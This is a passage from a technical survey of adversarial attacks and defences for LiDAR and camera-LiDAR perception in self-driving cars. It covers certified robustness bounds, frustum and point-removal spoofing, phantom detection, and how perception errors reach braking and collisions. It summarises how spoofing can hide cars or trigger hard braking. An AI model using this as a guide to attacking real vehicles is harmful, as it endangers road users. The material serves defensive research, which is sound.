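*Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (Zhou, Wang and Chen, 2025) proposes FreqCert, a defence with guarantees against small shifts of the points. FreqCert links each point to its neighbours and sorts the points by how quickly the shape varies around them. It then draws 32 overlapping groups of 128 points, classifies each group, and takes a vote over the results. Certified accuracy on ModelNet40 falls to zero at a total L2 movement of about 0.12. Spread evenly over 1,024 points, that is about 1 centimetre per point on a car.

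Even this small guarantee is doubtful. The stated limit depends on when points change groups, not on how the classifier responds to movement. If every point moves slightly, every group contains altered coordinates even if no point changes groups, so the classifier could change its votes. The proof would need an assumption about the classifier that the theorem doesn't state.

Other certificates cover changes to the whole shape, such as rotation, bending or twisting. *3DeformRS* (2022) and *TPC* (2022) apply smoothing to these transformations, so a large rotation doesn't count as thousands of separate point movements. TPC certifies 84.2% accuracy for rotations of up to 20 degrees about the vertical axis and 81.3% for up to 180 degrees, which covers every heading. An earlier method, 3DCertify, calculates limits on the network's output for all allowed inputs, but its exact verification reached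 only 64 points, while 3DeformRS scales to the 1,024 that classifiers normally use. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) builds on 3DCertify to verify small PointNets against shifts of 0.005 per coordinate, or about 1.3 centimetres on a car. None of these certificates covers an attacker who adds or deletes points.

### How the bounds compare with spoofing

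With 400 groups, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 200 additions or deletions, or 100 moves. The limit of 100 often applies, because a spoofed point in front of a car usually replaces a return from that car. Spoofers have placed more than 6,000 points in a chosen pattern on a stationary VLP-16 and at least 1,000 on a car travelling at 60 km/h.

The gap is much larger in road scans, because a real car returns far fewer than 10,000 points. The next table uses the average KITTI cars from the Shadow-Catcher measurements and keeps PointCert's group size of 25 points. It assumes every group votes correctly, so the limits are optimistic.

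| Distance | Points on car | Groups | Most additions or deletions certified | Most moves certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 m | 2,040 | 81 | 40 | 20 |
| 10–15 m | 865 | 34 | 17 | 8 |
| 15–20 m | 405 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 20–25 m | 208 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

Smaller groups would raise these limits, but only until the groups have too few points to classify.

A certificate could instead assume that the attacker can reach only a limited angular window, which is closer to how spoofing works. Each group would then be a narrow sector of the scan, and a spoofer would affect only a few groups however many points it changed. But a 10-degree window covers a whole car at about 10 metres or more, so no untouched sector would contain evidence of the car. The certificate might therefore protect the rest of the scene but not the targeted car.

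### Why detectors are harder to certify

A classifier's certificate only has to guarantee that one label stays the same, while a detector's certificate for a real car has to guarantee that some box still overlaps the car enough, with high enough confidence, after every allowed change. The boxes also affect one another, because the detector discards a box that overlaps a higher-scoring one.

Phantom objects make this harder still, because a defender has to prove that no false box appears anywhere on an empty road. Certifying each of PointPillars' 220,000 ground squares separately at PointGuard's error rate could produce up to 22 wrong certificates per scan on average.

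Splitting the scan also harms a detector more than a classifier. With 400 groups, an average car at 15 to 20 metres would have about one point in each group, too few for any detector to find it.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COMMIT*, certify a narrower task for detectors that combine a camera and LiDAR. One car stands ahead of the vehicle, and the attacker may rotate it by up to 30 degrees or change its distance between 10 and 15 metres. COMMIT adds random noise to the image and the point cloud and uses the median of the detector's outputs. It tests closely spaced angles or distances, with 1,000 noisy copies for each, then uses a lower percentile of the outputs to cover the positions in between:

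$$q_{\text{low}}=\Phi(-s), \qquad s^2=\left(\frac{M_x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2+\left(\frac{M_p}{\sigma_p}\right)^2$$

Here q_low is the lower percentile written as a fraction, s is positive or zero, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. M_x is the largest difference between any allowed image and the nearest tested one, M_p is the same quantity for point clouds, and σ_x and σ_p are the noise levels. If s equals 1, the lower percentile is the 16th, and the lowest 16th-percentile confidence among the tested positions is a guaranteed minimum for all positions. The same method bounds each coordinate of the box, which gives a minimum overlap with the true box.

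Huang, Li and colleagues tested four detectors in the CARLA simulator, in 62 scenes for each kind of change. The table gives the share of scenes with a certified confidence of at least 0.8 ("found") and the share with a certified overlap of at least 0.5 ("overlap").

| Detector | Sensors | Found, ±10° | Overlap, ±10° | Found, ±30° | Overlap, ±30° | Found, 10–15 m | Overlap, 10–15 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
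| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | LiDAR | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 88.7% | 100% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main results for rotation, 100% certified detection and 53.23% certified overlap, come from different detectors, but a self-driving car needs both from the same one. FocalsConv always finds the car but has no certified overlap, while CLOCs has the best overlap at 30 degrees but is certain to find the car in only half of the scenes. Adding a camera doesn't guarantee an improvement, since FocalsConv certifies nothing when the distance varies over the full range.

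The proof holds with 95% confidence and assumes that the scan changes smoothly enough between neighbouring test positions, which Huang and colleagues checked only by experiment. They consider it straightforward to extend the proof to several objects. But COMMIT doesn't cover added points, deleted points or phantom objects. *MMCert* (2024) proposes a more general certified defence for models that combine several kinds of input.

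Recent work on LiDAR detectors has mostly produced better tests. *Hi-ALPS* (2025) argues that a successful attack alone doesn't measure robustness, because the detector may be weak or the attack unusually strong, so it tests six detectors at increasing perturbation levels. This makes comparisons clearer but doesn't rule out a stronger attack at the same level. The 2026 studies by Zhang and colleagues (ATLAS) and Chandorkar and colleagues are also empirical. No published certificate appears to protect a complete LiDAR detector against both added and deleted points, so defenders still have to test one with adaptive attacks.

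## Adding cameras and earlier frames

Most self-driving systems have camera images and earlier LiDAR scans in addition to the current scan. Whether a hardened LiDAR model keeps its robustness in such a system depends largely on where the system combines the data.

### Early, feature-level and late fusion

Early fusion combines the sensors' data before the 3D detector runs. In Frustum PointNet, for example, a camera network draws a 2D box around each object in the image. The system extends the box into a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens with distance from the camera, and a second network finds one object among the LiDAR points inside it. If the camera network misses a car, the second network never receives the car's points, so hardening the second network against LiDAR attacks doesn't help detect that car.

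Feature-level fusion runs a separate network on each sensor's data, then combines the resulting features and passes them through shared layers that produce a single set of boxes. The shared layers learn how much weight to give each sensor by training on ordinary driving data, in which camera and LiDAR rarely disagree. With so few conflicts in the training data, unusually strong features from one sensor can outweigh correct features from the other.

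Late fusion runs a complete detector on each sensor's data and combines the boxes, often with fixed rules. Let H be the share of cars that an attack hides. If the system keeps every box that either detector reports, the attack has to defeat both:

$$H_{\text{fused}} \le \min(H_{\text{camera}},\,H_{\text{LiDAR}})$$

If the system keeps only the boxes that both detectors report, an attacker can hide an object by defeating either one, so H for the fused system is at least the larger of the two detectors' values. Requiring agreement does help against phantoms, because the system then accepts a phantom only if both detectors report it, whereas a system that accepts either detector's boxes also accepts either detector's phantoms.

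### Phantoms that the camera can rule out

In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) measured how much protection fusion gives without adversarial training. They added the points of partly hidden cars to KITTI scans, 10 to 200 points at a time, and left the camera images unchanged. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three fused detectors, Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD. A fourth, EPNet, was vulnerable, but nearly 40% of the boxes it outputs on unaltered data are false.

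Not every fused detector has that protection. In ATLAS, LoGoNet accepted 37% of the hardest phantoms despite its camera input, the same share as DSVT, which uses only LiDAR. The ATLAS phantoms have up to five times as many points, which may produce LiDAR features strong enough to outweigh an image of an empty road. Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet also differ from LoGoNet in design. They search for objects only where the camera network has found one, so an isolated phantom lies outside their search area.

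### The frustum attack

A single camera measures an object's direction but not its distance. If the camera has focal length f, a point at sideways position X, height Y and forward distance Z appears in the image at

$$u=\frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v=\frac{fY}{Z}$$

Multiplying a point's coordinates X, Y and Z by the same number doesn't change its pixel coordinates u and v. An attacker can therefore add false LiDAR points in front of or behind a real car, along the same line of sight, and they will still match the car's pixels. Hallyburton and colleagues call this the frustum attack. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the car is.

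They simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on three LiDAR-only and four fused detectors. Each attack placed 2 to 200 points between 10 metres in front of a target car and 30 metres behind it. With every detector, some combination of distance and number of points created a phantom for nearly every target 15 to 40 metres away. A target counted as a success if any combination worked, so this result doesn't show how often a single attempt succeeds. The smallest successful attack averaged fewer than 20 points for nearly all the detectors, and random clusters worked about as well as points copied from real cars.

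The attack can also hide the target. In one example, a car 25 metres away returned 238 points, and the attack added 20 random points 7 metres behind it. Frustum PointNet, which reports one object per frustum, put its box around the false points instead of the real car. At 35 metres, the attack could hide about half the cars from every detector except EPNet.

Checks on a single LiDAR scan gave little protection, because few beams pass through a phantom object in a real car's shadow. At least 92% of the successful attacks still worked after CARLO checked the bounding boxes.

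The car's size in the image is another clue. If a car fills a box h pixels high, its height should be hZ/f. Moving a 1.5-metre-high car's reported position from 25 to 32 metres away would raise its implied height to 1.92 metres, which is more like a van's. A fused detector could learn to use this clue if its training data included frustum phantoms. The clue is weak for small displacements, though, since a 2-metre shift at 25 metres changes the implied height by only 8%.

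Hallyburton and colleagues also tested the attack on a real VLP-16, with the spoofer behind a target car. They could move the false points nearer and farther, but only while the LiDAR and the spoofer stood still. That limit matters less now that spoofers can target cars at driving speed.

The explainability-aware frustum attack of June 2026, by You and colleagues, has a similar name but hides real objects by attacking their most important sectors. It still hid more than 94% of cars with the aiming errors expected from real spoofing equipment. At the point removal rates expected at 50 km/h, attacking the three most important sectors hid 92.7% of pedestrians, compared with 67.4% when sectors were chosen without regard to importance.

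You et al. tested only LiDAR detectors and left fusion to future work. A camera could still detect the hidden object, because the attack doesn't alter the image. A late-fusion system that keeps camera-only boxes would report it, although with a less certain distance. Frustum PointNet might do worse, because it would get the object's direction from the image but would have to find its position from whatever LiDAR points remained.

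### Objects that deceive both sensors

The camera provides independent evidence against spoofing because the attacker changes only the LiDAR data, whereas a physical object changes both. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the shapes of a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car by moving each vertex coordinate by at most 2 centimetres. They did not change the colours, since changing the shape affects the image as well as the points.

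They tested four combinations of a LiDAR detector and a camera detector from Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems that merge the detectors' boxes by fixed rules. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object 7 metres ahead, so no late-fusion rule could have recovered it. In 100 KITTI scenes per combination, attacks succeeded 91 to 100% of the time, while random shape changes of a similar average size succeeded only 8% of the time. The attacker needed full access to both models, but objects designed for one combination also worked against the others about 75% of the time.

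Cao and colleagues then printed an altered cone at about one seventh of full size and recorded it with a real camera and LiDAR. Both detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while an ordinary cone went undetected at only one. In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked MMF, a detector with a feature-level design. They extended the earlier rooftop attack by optimising the object's colours as well as its shape, and used the same object for every car in a dataset. They tested the attack on KITTI and on XENITH, a set of 77,818 vehicle samples from North American cities.

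To find out which sensor was responsible for the failures, they also optimised objects using gradients from only one branch of the network, but still added each object to both the image and the scan. In the table, an attack succeeds if it hides the car carrying the object or creates at least one phantom.

| Detector | Branch used to optimise the object | KITTI, success | XENITH, car hidden | XENITH, phantom created | XENITH, success |
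|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR only | LiDAR | 33.2% | 23.8% | 10.7% | 32.6% |
| Fused | None (random object) | 7.6% | 5.1% | 4.2% | 9.2% |
| Fused | LiDAR | 10.1% | 9.5% | 6.2% | 15.3% |
| Fused | Camera | 28.4% | 42.8% | 10.8% | 49.6% |
| Fused | Both | 34.7% | 43.2% | 11.8% | 49.8% |

On XENITH, adding a camera halved the success of attacks that used only the LiDAR branch. But attacks that used both branches of the fused detector succeeded more often than attacks on the LiDAR-only detector. On KITTI, the two detectors were about equally vulnerable.

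The camera branch caused most of the failures, although this comparison doesn't fully separate the effects of the two sensors. An object optimised through the camera branch can also have an unusual shape, which alters the LiDAR points. Testing the same shape in a neutral colour would show how much of the effect came from the image.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar imbalance between cameras and radar. Across five fused designs, altered camera images severely reduced accuracy, while altered radar points generally did less harm. The study used eight kinds of change to camera images and three to radar points, and changes to images and point clouds have no common scale, so the imbalance may partly reflect how strong the chosen attacks were.

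MMF also produced phantom detections far from the rooftop object. The network projects image features into 3D, so features from the object's pixels can attach to LiDAR points far behind it. Tu and colleagues give two reasons. First, each image feature depends on a patch of surrounding pixels, so the object affects features beyond its own outline. Second, the camera takes its picture in an instant, while the LiDAR takes time to complete a scan. If a scan takes a tenth of a second, a car at 54 km/h moves 1.5 metres during it, which can shift a point by several pixels in the image.

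### Following objects over time

A tracker combines detections from successive frames and predicts where each object should appear next. Hallyburton and colleagues used a Kalman filter, the standard method, which accepts a new detection only if

$$z^{\mathsf T}S^{-1}z \le \tau$$

where z is the difference between the detected and predicted positions, S describes the expected error, and τ is the limit. They set τ so that 99% of genuine detections should pass. For a 3D position, that makes τ about 11.3. With an expected error of 0.5 metres in each direction, a detection up to 1.7 metres from the predicted position along one axis would still pass. Accepting it also changes the object's estimated speed, which makes room for a larger displacement in the next frame.

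In a highway test, the attacker injected 60 points in each of five frames over one second, gradually moving them away from the car ahead. The tracker accepted the change and estimated that the car was accelerating away, although the real gap was constant. Adaptive cruise control would respond by speeding up. In another test, the attacker placed false points behind a stationary car 35 metres away and moved them towards the victim over two seconds. The tracker accepted eight of the ten false positions, and its predicted path led to a collision about one second later.

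*ADoPT*, by Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023), looks for phantoms by tracking the points themselves instead of the detector's boxes:

1. Estimate how each point moves from one scan to the next, which researchers call scene flow.
2. Use these movements to shift the points of the last ten scans, or one second of driving, to where they should be now.
3. Add the new scan and group nearby points into clusters.
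4. Discard every cluster that contains a point from the past. A remaining cluster has appeared from nowhere and may be a phantom.

A phantom can distort the first step, because the method may match real points from the old scan to false points in the new one. Cho and colleagues therefore estimate the movements by minimising

$$L = L_{\text{Chamfer}}+\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i,j}M_{ij}\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

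The first term is the Chamfer distance between the shifted old scan and the new one. The second term makes the points of one object move together. In it, v_i is the estimated movement of point i, N is the number of clustered points, and M_ij is 1 if points i and j belong to the same cluster and 0 otherwise.

The table shows results on nuScenes. Dense phantoms have up to 200 points and sparse ones up to 64. 3D-TC2 is an earlier method that compares an object's predicted motion with the detector's boxes, which come from PointPillars here. A false alarm is an unattacked frame flagged as attacked.

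| Method | False alarms, dense test | Dense car found | Dense cyclist found | Dense pedestrian found | False alarms, sparse test | Sparse car found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2% | 48.0% | 49.4% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 54.4% |
| 3D-TC2 | 20.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 56.9% | 16.6% | 53.5% |
| ADoPT | 4.5% | 97.2% | 98.3% | 95.2% | 9.3% | 85.4% |

ADoPT's main advantage is with small objects, whose boxes are often inaccurate. Its 4.5% false alarm rate is still high for use in a car, since at ten scans per second it means about one false alarm every two seconds. Cho and colleagues also chose different clustering settings for dense and sparse phantoms, apparently using the same scans as in the final results, but on the road the type of attack isn't known in advance. The method also takes 2.1 seconds, during which a car at 60 km/h travels 35 metres. A coarser version takes 0.7 seconds but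 keeps only about 87% of the accuracy.

The fourth step also limits what ADoPT can detect. A phantom has no history in its first frame, but by the next frame its earlier points are part of the history, and any new cluster that contains one of them passes. A phantom that passes the first check can therefore stand still or move smoothly without raising another alarm. If the clustering distance of 0.25 is in metres, a phantom moving at up to 2.5 m/s would stay close enough to its previous points even if the method estimated no movement.

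Cho and colleagues designed ADoPT for phantoms that appear in a single frame and left attacks over several frames to future work. They suggest deleting false points as soon as the method finds them, so that the points never enter the history. Deletion wouldn't help against a phantom that starts right next to a real car, because the two form one cluster. Cho and colleagues report this merging as the main cause of missed phantoms and consider it harmless, since a real object is there anyway. But the frustum attack can start at the target and then move the false points away. If each step is small enough, the phantom may never form a cluster without a history.

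ADoPT also doesn't check for objects that disappear. A removal attack leaves points from past scans with no match in the new scan, and the fourth step ignores these points. Detecting removal would require finding them and then determining whether the object had driven away, passed behind something or lost its LiDAR returns.

### Hardening one branch or the whole system

Training the fused model end to end requires attacks that are consistent across sensors. For a physical object m, let R_L(x_L, m) and R_C(x_C, m) be the LiDAR scan and camera image after adding the object to both. The training problem is then

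$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{m} L\big(\theta,\,R_L(x_L,m),\,R_C(x_C,m),\,y\big)\right]$$

The attacker chooses one object, and its shape and colour determine both the LiDAR scan and the camera image. Altering them separately would train the detector on pairs that no object could produce. For LiDAR spoofing, only the scan changes.

Tu and colleagues trained MMF in this way. To save computation, they reused one object, as in the earlier rooftop training, and updated it five times for each update of the detector. On XENITH, this reduced the attack's success rate from 49.8% to 15.0%. They then added feature denoising, which averages each feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image, to the camera branch. This reduced the success rate to 10.8%, and average precision on clean data fell only from 84.6 to 84.0. Compressing the images is much easier but had almost no effect.

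The improvement was much greater for hidden cars than for phantoms. With denoising, the share of cars hidden fell from 43.2% to 3.6%, which is below the 5.1% that random objects hid from the original detector. The phantom rate fell only from 11.8% to 7.5%, compared with 4.2% for random objects. Tu and colleagues attribute the remaining phantoms partly to image features that attach to the wrong LiDAR points, which adversarial training doesn't correct. The training may also fail against other attacks, since it used only rooftop objects.

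The evidence for hardening only one branch comes from the camera side. Cao and colleagues retrained Autoware's camera detector on images of altered objects but left Apollo's LiDAR detector unchanged because its training data isn't public. For the bench, the share of attacks that deceived both detectors fell from 100% to 69%. Adversarial training with two PGD steps reduced the share only to 95%, probably because two steps were too few to produce damaging objects.

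A hardened LiDAR detector should help a late-fusion system that keeps LiDAR-only boxes, because the attack can't hide more cars from the whole system than it hides from the hardened detector. The same limit doesn't apply to phantoms, because the system would also keep any phantom that the camera detector reports.

Hardening the LiDAR branch alone looks less promising with feature-level fusion. Attacks on MMF through the camera branch alone succeeded 49.6% of the time on XENITH, almost as often as attacks through both branches. A more robust LiDAR branch would not stop the camera attacks unless the later layers also learned to rely more on LiDAR. Those layers need retraining because they were trained on the old branch's features, but retraining the LiDAR branch with them on clean data could undo its robustness.

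None of the papers cited here puts an adversarially trained LiDAR model into a fused system and measures how much of its robustness remains. An experiment could compare four versions of one fused detector:

- ordinary training throughout
- a hardened LiDAR branch with fixed parameters, and later layers retrained on clean data
- the same hardened branch, retrained together with the later layers on clean data
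- adversarial training of the whole detector

Each version should be tested against new attacks through the LiDAR alone, the camera alone and both together, including frustum phantoms that move over several frames. If the second version resists LiDAR attacks but the third doesn't, the retraining has removed the robustness. If only the fourth withstands attacks through the camera, hardening the LiDAR branch alone isn't enough.

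Joint training also needs a mix of attacks. If every attacked example has a misleading image, the detector may learn to ignore the camera and lose the protection that fusion gave it against isolated phantoms. The training data should therefore include clean pairs, spoofed scans with clean images, altered images with clean scans, and objects that affect both sensors.

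## From detection errors to braking and collisions

A detector's boxes affect the car's motion only through several later steps. A tracker first links the boxes from successive scans into tracks, one for each object. A prediction module extends the tracks a few seconds into the future. A planner then chooses a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and a controller turns that plan into steering, acceleration and braking. Any of these steps can remove a detection error or make it worse, so the share of frames in which an attack succeeds can differ from the crash rate.

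### How a tracker filters errors

Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row to create a track, and a phantom appears independently in half of the frames. The probability that it appears in any given three consecutive frames is 0.5³, or 0.125. A longer attack is more likely to create a track because it includes more sets of three consecutive frames. At ten scans per second, the probability of at least one run of three detections is 0.51 within a second and 0.92 within the 32 frames of an ATLAS attack.

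Persistent spoofing breaks the assumption that frames are independent, because the phantom's points and surroundings change little between scans. With an ASR of 0.5 over 32 frames, the tracker confirms the phantom at the third frame if the detector accepts it in the first 16 frames and rejects it in the last 16, but never confirms it if the detector accepts it only in every second frame.

Suppose the tracker deletes a track after five consecutive misses. If a removal attack hides a car in 99% of frames, with each frame independent of the others, a given run of five frames deletes the track with probability 0.95. At 90% the probability is 0.59, and at 77% it is 0.27. A hardened detector that still misses the car in most frames could therefore help a lot, provided its detections are spread out.

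A tracker that keeps objects longer after their last detection protects better against removal attacks, but it also keeps phantoms longer. The tracker described earlier, which keeps objects for two seconds without a detection, would keep a confirmed phantom for two seconds after the spoofing stopped.

### Which errors reach the brakes

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. They drew each kind of attack as a graph that runs from the attack, through errors in the software, to a physical outcome such as a collision. At each link, the error must meet a condition to go further. The conditions depend on how precisely the attacker controls the error, how large it is, how many frames it lasts, whether it changes over time, how close it is to the victim, and whether the victim is moving.

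An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames gets at most a "medium" rating for continuity. Medium continuity is enough to affect a tracker, which can turn intermittent detections into a continuous track. Misleading the prediction module requires "high" continuity and an error that changes over time. A collision or hard braking requires an error close to a moving victim. The ratings are qualitative, so the 90% limit is best treated as a rule of thumb. Fifteen security researchers checked graphs of papers they knew well. They mostly found the graphs accurate, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty.

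In their example, a phantom car can cause hard braking in two ways. It can appear close ahead, though they consider phantoms within 5 metres hard to produce against modern sensors and robust detectors. It can also appear at medium range and move. If the spoofing lasts long enough, the tracker assigns the phantom a speed, and the prediction module extends its path across the victim's. The planner then brakes hard to avoid the predicted conflict.

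The direct route may be more practical than the 5-metre figure suggests, because the time to collision depends on speed as well as distance. A car travelling at 60 km/h would reach a stationary phantom 20 metres ahead in 1.2 seconds. The phantoms in ATLAS appear 15 to 20 metres ahead, so at that speed they could trigger emergency braking without involving the prediction module.

Real driving software also contains filters that simplified research systems leave out. Apollo smooths an object's path before prediction and may skip prediction for slow objects. It uses a neural network to predict an object's path only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. An attack on that network may therefore have no effect in much ordinary traffic.

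The same software can also turn a brief error into a serious one. In a test on nuScenes data, Zhang, Luo and colleagues changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker handled the two classes separately, so it discarded the car's track and started a new one. The new track was too short for the prediction module to use, so the car had no predicted path. A test that checks only whether a box overlaps the car would miss this failure.

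### How prediction amplifies small box errors

Suppose the box around a car 1.8 metres wide drifts sideways by 6 centimetres per scan for five scans. After the full 30-centimetre shift, the box still overlaps the correct one by 0.71, so the car counts as detected even under Waymo's strict threshold of 0.7, and the per-frame ASR would be zero. But at ten scans per second, the car appears to be moving sideways at 0.6 m/s. A predictor that assumes constant speed would put it another 1.8 metres to the side after three seconds, possibly in the victim's lane.

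*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) exploited this effect with ordinary objects placed around a parked car. The objects shifted the car's detected box, so the prediction module forecast that the car would pull out. The attack search used full knowledge of the victim's detector, tracker and predictor.

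In attacks on 100 nuScenes scenes, up to 63% of the predicted paths for a parked car crossed the victim vehicle's planned path. This share is reported as a "collision rate", but the collisions are imaginary. The real danger is the victim's response. In a test with a smaller search budget, more than half of 400 planned paths changed to sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change.

They also placed two A3-sized pieces of cardboard around a parked Tesla and drove a test car past at 5 and 10 km/h. The attack changed the planned path by more than 1 metre in 18 of 20 trials, while randomly placed cardboard never did. They ran the driving software on the recorded scans afterwards, so the trials measured changes in the plan, not actual braking. Zhang, Luo and colleagues also object that Apollo would not predict a path for a parked car, which would stop the attack.

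In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026) studied cars that share sensor data with one another, and had one car send false data. Shifting a detected vehicle by at most 0.5 metres per frame changed its predicted path by up to 10 metres on average. In tests with a moving car in a driving simulator, shifts towards the victim's lane caused unneeded braking in 75% of scenarios. The false data came over the radio link, so the result shows how much the software that runs after detection can amplify a small error, but not whether a LiDAR spoofer could produce that error.

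### Removal attacks on a complete driving system

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) tested point removal in closed loop, where the car's actions change what its sensors record next. Their attack creates false returns so close to the LiDAR that the driving software discards them, leaving no points in the attacked direction. They measured the attack on a VLP-16 LiDAR, then simulated it on a car that had a 64-beam sensor and ran Apollo 5.0.

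The simulated car accelerated towards a crosswalk at up to 32 km/h. A pedestrian or a stopped car stood at one of five positions across the road. The attack removed every point in a 5- or 10-degree window, starting when the approaching car was 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 metres from the obstacle. Without an attack, Apollo began to slow at about 46 metres and stopped more than 10 metres short, so the attacks planned for 10 metres never started.

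Under attack, the car kept accelerating and could hit the obstacle. In one example, the 10-degree attack hid a pedestrian completely, while the 5-degree attack delayed detection until it was too late to stop. Collisions were possible even when the obstacle was inside the attacked window for only 40% of the drive. The results are mainly speed curves, which show that collisions can happen but not how often.

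An obstacle that reappears is avoidable only if the remaining distance d satisfies

$$d > \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. (The paper prints the inequality the wrong way round.) With firm braking at 6 m/s², a car needs 6.6 metres to stop from 32 km/h and 23 metres from 60 km/h. Waiting 0.3 seconds for the tracker to confirm the obstacle adds 2.7 and 5 metres, respectively.

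The simulation assumed that the attack always removed all of the target object's points, which the road test did not achieve. As a car approached a traffic cone at about 5 km/h, the attack removed at least 90% of the cone's points 92.7% of the time and all of them 83.6% of the time. As the tracking arithmetic shows, even occasional detections can keep a tracker from dropping an object.

A hardened detector could also use points outside the attacked window. Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues gradually widened the window on KITTI scans with targets 6 to 28 metres away. Average confidence in a car fell below the detection threshold at 6 degrees for PointPillars and 15 degrees for Apollo, but removing every point from all the cars required a 24-degree window. At widths between each detector's failure point and 24 degrees, some cars still return points, so training may help the detector find them.

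Defences against phantom objects can make it easier to hide real ones. When CARLO checked PointPillars' bounding boxes, the removal attack could hide a car with a window about 0.8 degrees narrower, because CARLO classified some partly removed cars as phantoms and deleted their boxes.

Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues also propose an alarm that triggers on any horizontal gap wider than 1 degree. It detected all 3,000 simulated attacks and wrongly flagged about 0.02% of KITTI scans, or about one every eight minutes of driving. It would probably miss removal attacks that scatter points at random distances, since these leave no clear gap.

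### Emergency braking and cruise control

Many cars have simple safety controllers that act on tracked objects. Automatic emergency braking estimates the time to collision (the distance to the object ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing) and brakes when that time gets too short. Adaptive cruise control adjusts the car's speed to keep a safe gap.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) tested both controllers in simulation. It changed the detector's output by deleting boxes, adding false ones, altering distances or making detections flicker, and did not simulate attacks on the point cloud itself. The study can therefore show which errors are dangerous, but not how often an attacker could cause them.

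Emergency braking started when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and cruise control kept a gap of at least 1.8 seconds. Each of six scenarios ran 120 times without injected errors. In highway driving, hiding the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds caused collisions in 27.3% of runs. When the car reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object, and braking began 0.6 seconds late on average.

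False boxes triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. Nearly three quarters of those boxes lasted less than 0.3 seconds. In 38.7% of the affected runs, the gap between vehicles then dropped below 1.2 seconds, which raises the risk of a rear-end crash.

Box errors also affected braking when the object stayed visible. Overestimating distance by 20% delayed braking by 0.5 seconds on average. Flickering detections made the car alternate between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

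Ganiuly and colleagues then changed only the controllers. Requiring an object to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking reduced false braking by 63.7%. This is consistent with most injected phantoms being short-lived, but a spoofer who can keep a phantom visible for longer would defeat the rule. Driving more slowly when detections became unstable reduced the highway collision rate from 27.3% to 9.4% but increased travel time by 6.8%.

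These figures need checking in another simulator. Even without injected errors, emergency braking started in 6.1% of runs, although the time to collision never fell below 1.6 seconds in any of them and the trigger was 1.2 seconds. Errors in the perceived distance or speed might explain the discrepancy. The finding that the results depend on how long an error lasts is more believable than the exact percentages, because it follows from how the controllers work.

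### Why detection scores are a poor guide to driving

*Adv3D* (2023), a study from the self-driving company Waabi, shows that detection accuracy and driving quality can be only weakly related. The researchers rebuilt 100 highway scenes in a simulator and searched for realistic vehicle shapes that would impair a complete LiDAR driving system. In ten of the scenes, they compared shapes chosen to harm different parts of the system. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so a high value means abrupt braking or acceleration.

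| Shape chosen to harm | Average precision | Planned sideways acceleration (m/s²) | Planned jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original shape) | 88.7 | 0.261 | 0.294 |
| Detection | 69.6 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| Prediction | 83.1 | 0.254 | 0.412 |
| Planning | 86.7 | 0.324 | 0.434 |
| All three | 75.4 | 0.411 | 0.410 |

The shape that harmed detection most barely changed the planned ride. The shape designed to disrupt planning lowered average precision by only two points but raised jerk by almost half. Training against the first shape could therefore greatly improve the detection score without improving the car's driving. However, the accelerations were all small, and the study measured comfort, not crashes.

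The researchers also searched for shapes in open loop, with the car following its recorded path, and then tested those shapes in closed loop. The shapes had almost no effect on one of the two driving systems. The other system predicts occupied space instead of boxes, and the shapes raised its detection score from 83.1 to 85.7 but also raised the jerk of the actual drive from 0.315 to 0.424. Shapes found in closed loop lowered detection scores for both systems and made both drive less smoothly.

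### Testing a hardened detector in closed loop

No published study appears to have tested an adversarially trained LiDAR detector in closed loop. *Adv3D* leaves training on its shapes to future work. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) tested attacks on complete driving systems from the CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking based on simulated driving, and recommends a standard leaderboard for such attacks. Until one exists, a defender has to build the test, with at least four outcomes:

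| Outcome | What to record |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Share of runs with a collision, and the speed at impact |
| Unneeded braking | Hard braking that doesn't happen when the planner receives the true boxes, and the gap to the car behind |
| Time to detection | Delay between an object coming into view and the tracker confirming it, and the distance left at that point |
| Clean driving cost | Travel time and unneeded braking per hour, without any attack |

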